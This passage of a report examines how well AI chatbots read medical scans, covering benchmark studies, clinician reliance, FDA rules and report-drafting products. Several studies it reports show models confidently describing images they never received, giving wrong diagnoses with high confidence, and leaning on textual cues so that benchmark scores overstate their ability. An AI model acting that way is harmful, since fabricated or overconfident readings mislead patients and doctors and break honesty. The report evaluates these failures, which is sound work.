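| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

GPT-5 had misdiagnosed one case of appendicitis as intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside another. Gemini 3.0 Pro located the swollen appendix, described the inflammation around it and gave the right diagnosis.

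The trainees' overall score of 45% may be too low, because Datta and colleagues also report higher trainee scores for each type of scan: 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, these average 56%, which would put Gemini 3.0 Pro about level with the trainees instead of ahead of them.

RadLE uses cases deliberately chosen to separate experts from beginners, which makes it harder than everyday practice. But it is easier in one way, because someone had already picked out an image that showed the disease, whereas a real CT scan may contain hundreds of slices. Every case also had a diagnosis to find, so the test could not measure specificity or penalize a chatbot for seeing disease in healthy people's scans.

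The first version also required models to name one diagnosis and write nothing else, so they could not express uncertainty. A second version, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and lets readers answer "I don't know". Readers also rate their confidence from 0 to 4. A correct answer given with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident error loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

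This scoring can reverse a ranking. Suppose a fully confident answer gains 10 points if right and loses 10 if wrong, and two readers each see 100 scans. The first always answers with full confidence and is right 60 times, scoring 600 − 400 = 200 points. The second is right 50 times, wrong 10 times and says "I don't know" 40 times, scoring 500 − 100 = 400 points. The second reader has fewer correct answers but twice the score, because a doctor can act more safely on that reader's confident answers.

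Radiologists scored 988.7 of a possible 2,000 points on RadLE 2.0, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists. So the best chatbots named the right disease nearly as often as the radiologists, but were worse at identifying when their answers might be wrong. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best model at identifying which cases to hand over to a human.

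The weakest results came from models that anyone can download and from models trained specifically for medicine. Many of these tried to answer nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

Chatbots can also struggle with narrower tasks. AuntMinnie described a study that tested models on using PET images to stage cancer, or work out how far it has spread. GPT-5 assessed the chest lymph nodes correctly in 76 of 120 cases (63%), and the other models did so in 72 or fewer. The researchers concluded that general-purpose models did worse than human experts at complex staging.

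### ClinEdge

In October 2026, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan reported in *ClinEdge* that newer products scored much lower. They tested seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Microsoft Copilot, on 32 cases from real patients, most involving X-rays of bones and joints. The systems usually had to propose treatment as well as read the image, and graders compared their answers with what had happened to the patient.

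Only 47 of the 224 answers passed, or 21%. The best systems passed eight cases and the worst passed five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All seven systems failed the same 11 cases.

A common mistake was to report one problem and miss another. One X-ray showed a broken thigh bone and a broken kneecap, and only two of the seven systems identified both. A third found only the thigh fracture. Another X-ray was of a 73-year-old woman who had fallen three years after a knee replacement. Most systems diagnosed a fracture around the implant, but some placed it in the thigh bone and others in the shin bone. Two recommended replacing the artificial knee, which the graders considered unnecessary.

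None of the failing answers expressed uncertainty or asked for a better image. Asking a second chatbot often would not have helped, because most of the systems chose the same wrong option on nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases. Results also varied with the form of the question. Six scenarios appeared both as a multiple-choice question and as an open question, and in 16 of the 42 resulting pairs of answers, a system passed one version and failed the other.

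Sharma and colleagues chose every case because it contained something they expected to mislead a system that relies on familiar patterns, so the 21% does not estimate how often chatbots are right about ordinary X-rays. They tested no doctors, so it is unclear how many of the cases would also have misled a doctor. Six scenarios appeared twice, leaving only 26 different ones, and each system had one attempt at each case.

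The lead author, an orthopedic surgeon, chose the cases, wrote the questions and did the first round of grading, though a panel of 19 physicians reviewed every grade. The team has kept 28 cases secret so that developers cannot train on them. It may charge companies to test their systems on these cases, so it has a commercial interest in a test that leading models fail. No maker of a tested system funded the work.

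### An exam on which a chatbot beat radiologists

Chatbots do much better on a Japanese specialist exam. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026) gave four models 327 exam questions with images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 85.3%. In the team's earlier work, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 45% on this exam, and images did not improve its score.

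On the 2025 exam, Gemini 3 Pro scored 88%. Five radiologists who had just passed that exam scored between 65% and 83%, averaging 72%. The comparison slightly favors the model, because the radiologists had to reconstruct their answers from memory or notes three months later and redo any questions whose answers they had forgotten. The official answers are not public, so at least three experienced radiologists agreed on the correct ones.

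The models also answered the questions without the images. On the 2025 exam, the three newest models still scored 77% to 81%, more than the radiologists' average with the images. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better with images (80%) than without them (81%). The questions describe the patient and list possible answers, so a model with enough medical knowledge can often choose correctly without the images. A high exam score is therefore weak evidence that a model can read scans.

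Miki and colleagues tested whether the models used the images at all by pairing each of 94 questions from the 2025 exam with images from a different question.

| Model | Correct with the right images | Correct with no images | Correct with the wrong images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 72 | 65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 73 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 76 | 71 |

Gemini 3 Pro gained 11 correct answers when given the right images and lost seven when given the wrong ones, so it must have been getting information from them. The other two models gained almost nothing from the right images on this exam, although the wrong ones misled them slightly.

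A model could choose the correct answer and still describe the images poorly. One question concerned a pregnant woman with a cyst on her left ovary that contained a suspicious-looking lump. All four models correctly chose a harmless type of cyst, while two of the five radiologists did not. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the lump, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side. Two radiologists rated the image descriptions in the answers. Hallucination was the most common fault among those they rated as poor, accounting for 47 of 109.

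### Describing images that do not exist

The most direct study of this problem is *Mirage*, a set of experiments from Stanford by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026). It uses "mirage" for an answer that describes an image the model never received, without any sign of doubt. In an ordinary hallucination, by contrast, a model might add a false detail when describing a real X-ray.

Researchers wrote 200 questions about images in 20 subjects and gave them to AI models without the images. One was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The right response is to say that there is no image. Leading models, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude, instead confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions that developers often use in tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

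Researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, including a chest X-ray and a brain MRI, without supplying the images, and repeated each request 200 times. It sometimes answered that the image was normal or gave no diagnosis, but it named a disease much more often, including heart attacks and skin cancer. If a photo of a mole failed to upload, a patient might get a false diagnosis of melanoma and never learn that the chatbot had not seen the photo.

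The third experiment measured how much of a model's test score depends on images. Asadi and colleagues gave four models six widely used sets of test questions, called benchmarks, with and without the images. They then calculated a mirage score:

Mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

A model's mirage score is its accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without images and 80% with them has a mirage score of 0.75, meaning it keeps three quarters of its accuracy without images. The models' average mirage scores were between 0.7 and 0.8. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 0.6 to 0.99, and the medical ones were toward the top of that range.

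A high mirage score does not always mean that a model has found clues in the text, because the formula does not subtract lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks consists of yes-or-no questions, which random guessing would answer correctly half the time. A model that scored 80% with the images and guessed at random without them would have a mirage score of 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.63.

Some figures in the paper are also less extreme than its summary. Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. But they also report that Gemini 3 Pro answered 32% of microscopy questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042) and 69% with them. That gives a mirage score of 0.47 and an improvement of about 37 percentage points, which is larger than the score without images. This fits the evidence from the Japanese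 exam that the model uses the images.

The researchers then trained a small language model that cannot process images on about 573,000 chest X-ray questions and their answers, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading image-reading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote plausible explanations of X-rays it had never seen. The model had presumably learned how right and wrong answers in the benchmark tend to be written, which the radiologists had no chance to do.

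Developers often look for such clues by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this check can miss many of these clues. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most kinds of question when they told it to guess than when they simply left the image out. The researchers suggest that a model told to guess becomes more cautious and uses fewer of the patterns hidden in the questions, but they did not examine its internal workings to confirm this.

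The proposed remedy is to discard every question that any of the compared models can answer without its image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from three benchmarks. Scores on the rest fell, and the ranking of the models changed on two of the three. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter probably leaves behind questions whose wording points toward a wrong answer, so the new scores are useful for comparing models but don't measure how well any of them interprets images.

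These results weaken any claim that a high score on a public benchmark shows a chatbot reads scans well. A company making that claim should at least report how the chatbot scores without the images, and preferably with the wrong images too. It should also test the chatbot on questions that have never been online. A written explanation is not enough evidence either, since models wrote equally convincing explanations with no image.

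The experiments do not show how well a chatbot performs when it receives a scan. Asadi and colleagues say they are not claiming that models never use images. A model that invents an X-ray when it has none may still read a real one correctly. RadLE is better evidence of that ability because its cases came with almost no text to help. The opposite mistake occurred in the ClinEdge tests, where DeepSeek replied that a CT scan was missing when the researchers had supplied it.

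### How people rely on the readings

Datta and colleagues surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found widespread use of consumer chatbots to discuss difficult cases and get a preliminary reading. The survey was too small to show how common this is among radiologists in general.

It then matters whether doctors can tell good advice from bad. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which ten readers interpreted 100 chest cases with a language model's suggestions and explanations. The model's advice was usually accurate in one arrangement and less accurate in the other. Readers were more likely to decide correctly when the model was highly confident, but better explanations also made them more likely to accept wrong advice. Readers with more expertise were less likely to be misled.

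This matches the earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which inexperienced radiologists performed far worse when the AI was wrong. It also suggests that a family doctor would be at greater risk of being misled than a radiologist, and that a patient could judge the answer only by the chatbot's tone and explanation.

A chatbot's tone is a poor guide to its accuracy. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* (Shin, Park and colleagues, 2026), chatbots answered patients' questions about radiologists' written reports, which should be easier than reading the scans. The chatbots made most of their safety-critical errors with high confidence.

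A model's stated confidence would be more useful if it were calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence were right about 90% of the time. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (Erickson and Salehi, 2026) measured the probabilities that five downloadable models assigned to each possible answer in seven radiology tasks. Some models did well, such as Clef, which was right 88.8% of the time on a collection of brain MRI scans, compared with 61.5% for the model it was built from. Even so, the paper concluded that a hospital would need to calibrate the probabilities on its own cases before using them in decisions, something a patient at home cannot do.

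Heavy use of AI might also make doctors worse at working without it. The Decoder cites a Polish study of doctors who regularly used AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies, which examine the bowel with a camera. When they worked without the AI, their detection rate was 22.4%, down from 28.4% before they started using it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and the AI was not a chatbot.

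Researchers know much less about what patients do with a chatbot's reading. They would need to follow patients for months to answer the important question of whether false alarms lead to unnecessary tests or false reassurance delays treatment. Baydili and colleagues point out that high average accuracy can hide dangerous individual errors, such as failing to send a seriously ill person to a doctor.

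### The case for letting people ask

Comparing a chatbot with a radiologist is unfair if the patient has no access to a radiologist. Someone X-rayed at a rural clinic may wait weeks for a specialist's report or be unable to pay for one. A reading about as good as a trainee's could be much better than none, especially if it gets a person with a serious injury to hospital sooner. Chatbots are also cheap, available at night and able to answer follow-up questions in plain language. IBTimes UK reported that some users called Grok's help life-changing in a medical crisis.

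A chatbot could also catch a radiologist's mistake. Two of the five new radiologists in the Japanese study chose the wrong answer for the ovarian cyst, and any of the four models would have given them a reason to look again.

Second opinions are less useful when they come with many false objections. Suppose radiologists read 1,000 scans and make an important mistake on 30. A chatbot catches half of these mistakes, but also wrongly disputes 10% of the 970 correct readings. It would raise 112 objections, of which 15, or about one in seven, would be right. That might be worthwhile if each objection only meant a radiologist spending a few minutes rechecking the scan, but it would be harmful if patients stopped their treatment or demanded a biopsy because of the false objections.

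The argument for access is therefore strongest when a chatbot's answer leads someone to seek care or ask a doctor a better question, and weakest when the answer is that everything looks fine. Many of the tests above included few or no healthy people, so they provide little evidence of how far to trust either kind of answer in someone without symptoms. Patients with a radiologist's report can also ask a chatbot to explain the terms in it, which does not require interpreting the scan.

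### Legal status in the United States

General chatbots have stayed outside FDA review because companies sell them for writing, programming and answering all kinds of questions, not for diagnosis. But a product's intended use also depends on how the company promotes it.

Musk's promotion of Grok is unusually direct. Many AI companies know that patients upload scans, but Musk urged patients to do it and told them they would get a diagnosis. xAI could reply that he was describing one of a general product's many uses, and it is uncertain how the FDA would weigh his remarks.

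Sparks (2024) argues in *Musk's Grok AI Faces Risks Over Unlicensed Medical and Legal Claims* that promoting Grok in this way could also violate state laws against practicing medicine without a license.

A company that does intend its software to help with diagnosis might hope to use an exemption that Congress created in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Software that qualifies is not a medical device at all, unlike a 510(k)-exempt product. The exemption covers decision-support software that meets four conditions:

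1. Its maker does not intend it to "acquire, process, or analyze a medical image" or certain other signals, such as those from laboratory tests.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

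Software that reads scans fails the first condition, no matter how accurate it is or how well it explains its results. If patients use it directly, it also fails the third. A program that suggests treatments to a doctor based on a radiologist's written findings could qualify, because a person has already interpreted the scan.

Images are probably treated differently because the software's work is hard to check. If a program recommends a drug because of a patient's age and kidney function, a doctor can look up both and compare them with the guideline. But a doctor who cannot read the scan has no independent way to check a program's report of a faint shadow in the lung. The mirage experiments strengthen this reasoning by showing that a model can give a detailed visual explanation without having used an image.

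In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision-support software for some programs that give a clinician a single recommendation. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against these programs if only one option is clinically appropriate and they meet the other conditions. Software that analyzes scans remains outside the exemption.

A general chatbot that does not qualify for the exemption is a device only if it meets the definition of one. It can therefore give the same answer about a chest X-ray as a start-up's software sold for diagnosing pneumonia, without the FDA authorization that the software needs, if the chatbot's maker does not intend it for diagnosis.

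## AI that drafts radiology reports and seeks FDA authorization

Software sold specifically for reading scans cannot stay outside FDA review the way a general chatbot can. Aidoc hopes to sell First Read, which analyzes a chest X-ray and writes a preliminary report for a radiologist to check, edit and sign. Aidoc (2026) announced on June 25 that the FDA had granted First Read a Breakthrough Device Designation, but noted in a footnote that the agency had not cleared or approved the software.

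Aidoc presents First Read as a way to save radiologists' time. The company cites a Neiman Health Policy Institute study, which found that the wait for an outpatient scan to be read more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. According to Healthcare Dive, Aidoc expects First Read to draft reports on more than 100 findings, but would not give the full list because the product is not yet on the market. The designation covers only four findings, all life-threatening.

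### What breakthrough designation requires and provides

To qualify, a device must provide more effective treatment or diagnosis of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating disease. It must also meet at least one of four conditions listed in Cardiovascular Business' *Cardiovascular device approvals continue to lead the FDA's Breakthrough Device Program*: it uses breakthrough technology, it has no approved alternative, it has significant advantages over existing products, or its availability is in patients' best interest.

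A company can apply for Breakthrough designation at any time before it asks for permission to market the device. The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page recommends that the application describe the device, its proposed use and its regulatory history, explain how it meets the criteria, and name the planned review route. The page does not list a finished clinical study among these items. The FDA aims to decide on the designation within 60 days.

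A successful applicant can hold short, focused discussions with FDA reviewers, go over its data collection plan with them, and seek their agreement on the design of a clinical study. Its later applications also get priority. This help could matter a great deal to companies that make report generators, because there is no settled way to test these tools. But the device must still meet the FDA's usual standards for safety and effectiveness before the company can market it.

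By June 30, 2026, the FDA had granted 1,320 designations and authorized 210 of the devices for the designated use, or about 16%. Many of the rest may still be in development or testing, so a lack of authorization does not necessarily mean a device failed. The FDA generally cannot disclose a designation until it authorizes the device, so until then the public learns of it only if the company announces it.

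The word "breakthrough" can also make a device sound more novel than it is. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* (2026) found that a surprising number of these devices reach the market through 510(k), which requires a similar device already on sale. In the first half of 2026, 15 of the 25 breakthrough devices on the FDA list of authorizations used 510(k). One was Aidoc's software for prioritizing CT scans of the body, which the agency cleared in January.

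Aidoc says that First Read has the same architecture as this cleared product and extends its "clinically validated foundation". The older product sorts CT scans by urgency, while First Read has to describe chest X-rays in words. The shared architecture is therefore not evidence that First Read's reports are accurate, though it may be a good reason to expect First Read to work.

Faster review also makes monitoring after sale more important. Kadakia and colleagues found that 9 of 75 breakthrough devices had been recalled after an average of 2.4 years on the market, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. About 41% of the follow-up studies the FDA required were delayed.

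### Whether the FDA has authorized any report generator

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that the FDA had authorized First Read or any other tool that writes free-text reports from scans. Two competitors were at the same stage. One, the maker of Cognita CXR, belongs to a subsidiary of Radiology Partners. In *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*, Hall (2026) described Cognita CXR as reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the breakthrough designation, which it received in March. The other, Harrison.ai, said in late November that its drafting software was for investigational use only.

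Some drafting software is already on sale, though that alone does not show that the FDA has reviewed it. Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026) describes a product that takes findings from other AI models that the radiology practice selects and puts them into each radiologist's usual report template. Under Dreyer's distinction between interpreting a scan and writing down someone's interpretation, much of the diagnostic work happens in those models. The drafting step can still introduce errors, such as turning "possible nodule" into "nodule".

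Outside radiology, the FDA may already have cleared a device that uses generative AI. Healthcare Dive reported in June that the company UpDoc had received clearance for a platform that uses large language models to contact patients between visits. The platform could, for example, adjust a diabetic patient's insulin dose within limits a doctor sets. This appears to contradict the government's statement in September that no authorized device was enabled by generative AI, unless the FDA does not consider the language model integral to what the device does.

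### Why free text is hard to validate

One phrase in a report can contain several claims. "Small left pleural effusion, unchanged" means that there is fluid around a lung, that it is on the left, that the amount is small, and that it was the same on an earlier scan. Any of these claims could be wrong. Leaving something out can also be an error, because a doctor who sees no mention of a collapsed lung will usually assume there isn't one.

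Small error rates add up over a long list of findings. Suppose a tool checks for 100 findings, and for each one it has a specificity of 99%. If the errors were independent, the chance that the report on a healthy person contained no false finding would be

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37

About 63% of healthy people would therefore get a draft with at least one false finding. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same difficult images, which would lower that share, but the drafts would still average one false finding each.

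Rare findings are also hard to test. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, testers need roughly 140 X-rays that show the finding. If it appears on 1 in 1,000 X-rays, they would have to search about 140,000 to find 140, and then do the same for every other rare finding. This may help explain why a company would begin with four findings even if its model can describe a hundred.

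A report can also mislead when all its findings are correct. "Cancer cannot be excluded" and "almost certainly harmless" could both describe the same spot, but the first is much more likely to lead to a biopsy. A draft might put an urgent finding in the last line, after a paragraph about mild arthritis. It might also call a nodule "stable" when nobody has compared it with an earlier scan.

The simplest way to score a draft is to count how many words it shares with a radiologist's report on the same scan. This can give a high score to a dangerous mistake. If the radiologist wrote "There is no pneumothorax" (no air around the lung), a draft that reads "There is a pneumothorax" matches three of the four words. "The lungs are fully expanded" matches none, though it is much closer in meaning.

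A better method is to break the AI draft and the radiologist's report into separate findings, each with a location, a severity and a label of present or absent, and compare the lists. Testers can then calculate sensitivity and specificity for each finding. But the software that extracts the findings makes mistakes, and the radiologist's report is an imperfect reference standard. If the radiologist missed a fracture, a draft that correctly mentions it will be marked wrong.

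Radiologists can instead read each draft beside the scan and grade the errors by how much harm they could do. This catches misleading wording, but it is slow, and experts may disagree about which errors matter. Finding out what happens when a busy radiologist edits the draft requires a reader study, because none of these methods tests that.

### What the makers have measured

Most figures for drafting tools come from their makers. In *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, Harrison.ai reported a pilot reader study in which radiologists who saw a draft took 49% less time to report than those without one (95% confidence interval, 43% to 54%). In a separate internal test of 14 types of finding, the drafts contained an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

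Neither number measures how often the drafts are wrong. The 63% covers only cases in which the radiologist was wrong and the draft could help, and leaves out those in which the draft could do harm. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 180 of the 200 abnormalities in a set of X-rays. The drafts would include about 13 of the 20 that the radiologist missed. If they also left out 26 of the other 180, and the radiologist trusted the drafts and overlooked half of those, the 13 lost would cancel the 13 gained. The time saving came from a different test, so it is also unclear whether radiologists working at the faster speed would notice the extra abnormalities in the drafts.

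Cognita's numbers have similar gaps. According to AuntMinnie's *Cognita CXR AI secures U.S. FDA breakthrough device designation*, the company's internal validation found that radiologists using the tool read X-rays 18% more efficiently on average and detected "certain findings" 16% to 65% better. They may have detected other findings no better, or even worse, and any increase in false alarms would count against the gains.

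The makers acknowledge that checking drafts is difficult. Aidoc's announcement lists errors, inconsistencies and automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too much) as known risks of generative AI in reporting. In a press article reproduced in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), Aidoc's chief executive, Elad Walach, said that the accuracy bar for useful assistance was "very, very high" because radiologists gain nothing from a draft they do not trust. Blankemeier, another developer, said in the same article that the length of some reports made reviewing drafts "a very challenging problem". Radiologists may miss errors if they skim a draft, but rechecking every sentence against the image may save them little time.

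### How DeepHealth got two products cleared

DeepHealth, a subsidiary of the imaging-center company RadNet, has obtained clearance for two related products by claiming less. One of them even generates reports.

That product analyzes breast ultrasound images. DeepHealth sells it as DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound, but the FDA cleared it on July 28, 2026, under the name SMART-B. Its intended use is "localization and characterization of breast ultrasound images" by trained physicians examining patients who already have a soft-tissue lump and a referral for diagnostic ultrasound. The software draws a box around a single lump in two views and assigns it a category on BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. It then describes the lump's shape, orientation, margin, internal echoes and effect on the sound behind it.

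SMART-B builds its report from these results, and the physician can change anything in it before signing. The software chooses from a limited set of terms, so it can describe a lump's shape only as round, oval or irregular. With one standard term for each of the five features, it could produce 720 different descriptions. Testers can compare every term with the one that experts chose, which they cannot do for open-ended prose.

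The company ran a reader study with 16 US radiologists and 589 patients, of whom 290 had cancer. Each radiologist read every case with and without the software, a month apart. The reference standard was a biopsy or, for harmless lumps, two years of follow-up. The predictive values below assume that 10% of patients have cancer, a more realistic share than the 49% in the study.

| Measure | Without SMART-B | With SMART-B |
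|---|---|---|
| AUROC (ranking cancers above harmless lumps) | 0.893 | 0.909 |
| Same measure, counting only correctly located lumps | 0.824 | 0.897 |
| Lumps correctly located | 93.3% | 98.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 18.7% | 18.6% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged patients without cancer) | 97.4% | 98.8% |

Average sensitivity rose by 8.0 percentage points, while specificity fell by 4.4 points. Among 1,000 such patients, 100 of them with cancer, radiologists using the software would find about eight more cancers and raise about 40 more false alarms. The company argues that this is a good trade because a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary biopsy. Many doctors would agree, and they can judge the trade using the numbers in the published summary.

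With the software, radiologists' agreement with the experts on how to describe the lumps barely changed for most terms and fell slightly for the margin. The study is better evidence that SMART-B helps radiologists find cancer than that it improves the wording of their reports. On its own, in a larger set of 972 patients, SMART-B had a sensitivity of 94.7% but a specificity of only 51.4%, so it flagged nearly half of the harmless lumps.

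DeepHealth's publicity is broader than the clearance. Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026) says the product "automates lesion detection, characterization and reporting". The clearance does not cover screening women who have no known lump, and it includes a warning that physicians should not base treatment decisions solely on the software. Healthcare Dive reported the 8% gain in sensitivity and the company's finding that the tool cuts interpretation time by 37%, but noted that the full results were unpublished. The FDA's statement does not list saving time among the tool's uses.

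The second product, Chest XRay, is the foundation-model software that the FDA cleared in September 2026. According to Imaging Technology News, the clearance covers detecting and locating four categories of abnormality: nodules, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), abnormalities of the central chest, and abnormalities of the space around the lungs. In *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026), DeepHealth executive Sham Sokka described this as translating a broadly trained model into "a precise, FDA-cleared clinical capability". The model may have learned to recognize much more, but DeepHealth would need further permission to market it for other uses, such as detecting broken ribs.

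An older product, ChestView US, uses the same four labels and shows what evidence such a claim can require. Innolitics describes a reader study of 240 cases in which the software raised the area under the curve, a measure like the AUROC, by 0.158 for emergency physicians and 0.057 for radiologists. A company can cover four labels with one such study, but a tool that writes roughly 100 findings would need a far larger study or a different kind of test.

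### The objection that clearance proves too little

Some researchers think even these narrow clearances can rest on weak evidence. Lunde argues that 510(k) lets gaps in evidence pass along a chain of predicates. If the FDA clears a device because it resembles an older one, and cleared that one because it resembled a still older one, there may be no good clinical study anywhere in the chain. But the amount of evidence behind a 510(k) clearance varies a great deal. SMART-B's maker ran a 16-reader study even though the device had a predicate, a 2021 breast ultrasound program called BU-CAD.

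Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined recall records for 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

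The study, in *JAMA Health Forum*, also found that 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for all 510(k) devices. That figure is a share of recalls, not of devices, and about 97% of the devices got through their first year without a recall. Many had been on the market for only a short time, so any recall they had was bound to be early.

A recalled product may stay on the market, since recalls also include fixes such as software updates. When Healthcare Brew (2025) asked the Department of Health and Human Services about the study, a spokesperson said the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers but remained committed to safe and effective devices. The spokesperson did not say whether companies should do more clinical testing before selling their devices. According to the article, the FDA had issued draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025.

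A later study weakens the link between missing evidence and recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled.

| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
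| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

Devices with a clinical study had a much lower recall rate than those without, but the difference in recall rates between software and hardware was even larger. A scanner can be recalled for a faulty cable or overheating, which has nothing to do with its AI. After adjusting for this and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated a first-year recall risk of 3.7% for a typical device with a clinical study and 4.9% for one without. The margins of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, which may explain part of their stronger result.

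The studies more firmly support the complaint that the public often cannot see the evidence. Ren and colleagues found either no clinical performance study or no information about one for 398 of the 903 devices (44%). Even reported studies may lack detail. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which examined the same devices, found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 that had been recalled, but design details for only four of those 13.

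Recalls are also a poor measure of a diagnostic tool's accuracy, because someone has to notice a problem first. A program that misses small tumors may never be recalled. The makers' best evidence from everyday use has the same weakness. Harrison.ai reports that it has processed more than 16 million studies in over 20 countries with no serious incidents or corrective actions. That is reassuring about crashes and obvious failures, but missed findings often go unreported, and most of those studies cannot have been processed by a drafting tool that is still investigational.

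Lee and colleagues suggest requiring studies that follow new patients, or issuing clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirming data. The second approach would suit report generators in one respect, because hospitals could save each draft and compare it with the report the radiologist signed. The edits would record the errors that radiologists caught, with little extra work. To count the errors they missed, the hospital would need a second reader who had not seen the draft, or follow-up data on the patient's outcome.

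## Companies warned for claiming more than they had shown

A company can break the law by making improper claims about a product it may lawfully sell. The FDA warned RadLogics in 2018 about its claims for chest CT software the agency had already cleared, and warned Exer Labs in 2025 about its claims for a movement-measuring app that was exempt from clearance. In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over the error rates it advertised for AI-written hospital summaries.

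The rules in these cases do not depend on the type of model. The FDA compared the claims with the permitted use, and Texas questioned whether the advertised numbers were accurate. RadLogics and Exer Labs were not selling generative tools, and Pieces was not selling an imaging tool, but both regulators could apply the same tests to a generative tool that reads scans.

| Product | What the maker could claim | What it advertised |
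|---|---|---|
| RadLogics' AlphaPoint | Helps professionals view and measure chest CT images | A "Virtual Resident" that finds and describes abnormalities before the radiologist looks |
| Exer Labs' Exer Scan | Measures movement during exercise rehabilitation | Screens for, diagnoses and treats disorders, including Parkinson's disease |
| Pieces' clinical summaries | Any error rate it could support | Fewer than one "severe hallucination" in 100,000 |

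### What "adulterated" and "misbranded" mean

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act forbids companies to sell adulterated or misbranded devices across state lines. A well-made device can be both, because the legal definitions of these terms are wider than their everyday meanings of "contaminated" and "wrongly labeled".

A device is adulterated if it needs premarket approval and has neither that approval nor a research exemption. This covers most unauthorized devices, because the law puts a new device in Class III until the FDA finds it equivalent to an older one or classifies it through De Novo. Poor control of design or manufacturing also makes a device adulterated.

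A device is misbranded if its maker should have filed a 510(k) application and did not. Makers of cleared devices must file a new application before a major change in intended use, and a new claim on a website can count as such a change. A device is also misbranded if its labeling is false or misleading. One unauthorized claim can therefore lead to both charges, and the FDA does not have to prove that the device gives wrong answers.

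### RadLogics and the "Virtual Resident"

The FDA had cleared AlphaPoint to help medical professionals review and analyze chest CT images. The software could outline structures and measure their density, which helps distinguish air, fluid and bone. Users could correct the results and produce a report. According to the clearance, AlphaPoint was "not intended to be the primary interpretation".

RadLogics advertised software closer to the report-drafting tools that Aidoc and its competitors now hope to sell. The FDA's *RadLogics, Inc. MARCS-CMS 515599*, a warning letter dated April 5, 2018, quotes the company's website at length. RadLogics promised that preliminary findings would be on the screen by the time a radiologist sat down to review a case. It compared the software to "a top resident" and said it was "not subject to human variability".

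A company video from November 2017 showed the time needed to read a chest CT falling from 12.5 to 9.5 minutes with the software, and presented an "Additional Nodule!" that the software had marked. A demonstration like this cannot establish sensitivity or specificity, because the company chooses the scan and viewers cannot tell whether the extra mark is a nodule.

The FDA had raised the problem privately almost two years before the letter. In a call on April 14, 2016, RadLogics agreed that AlphaPoint was not cleared for the advertised uses and needed a new 510(k). The company took down its website and videos, but later put the website back with the same claims, updated the video and issued a new press release.

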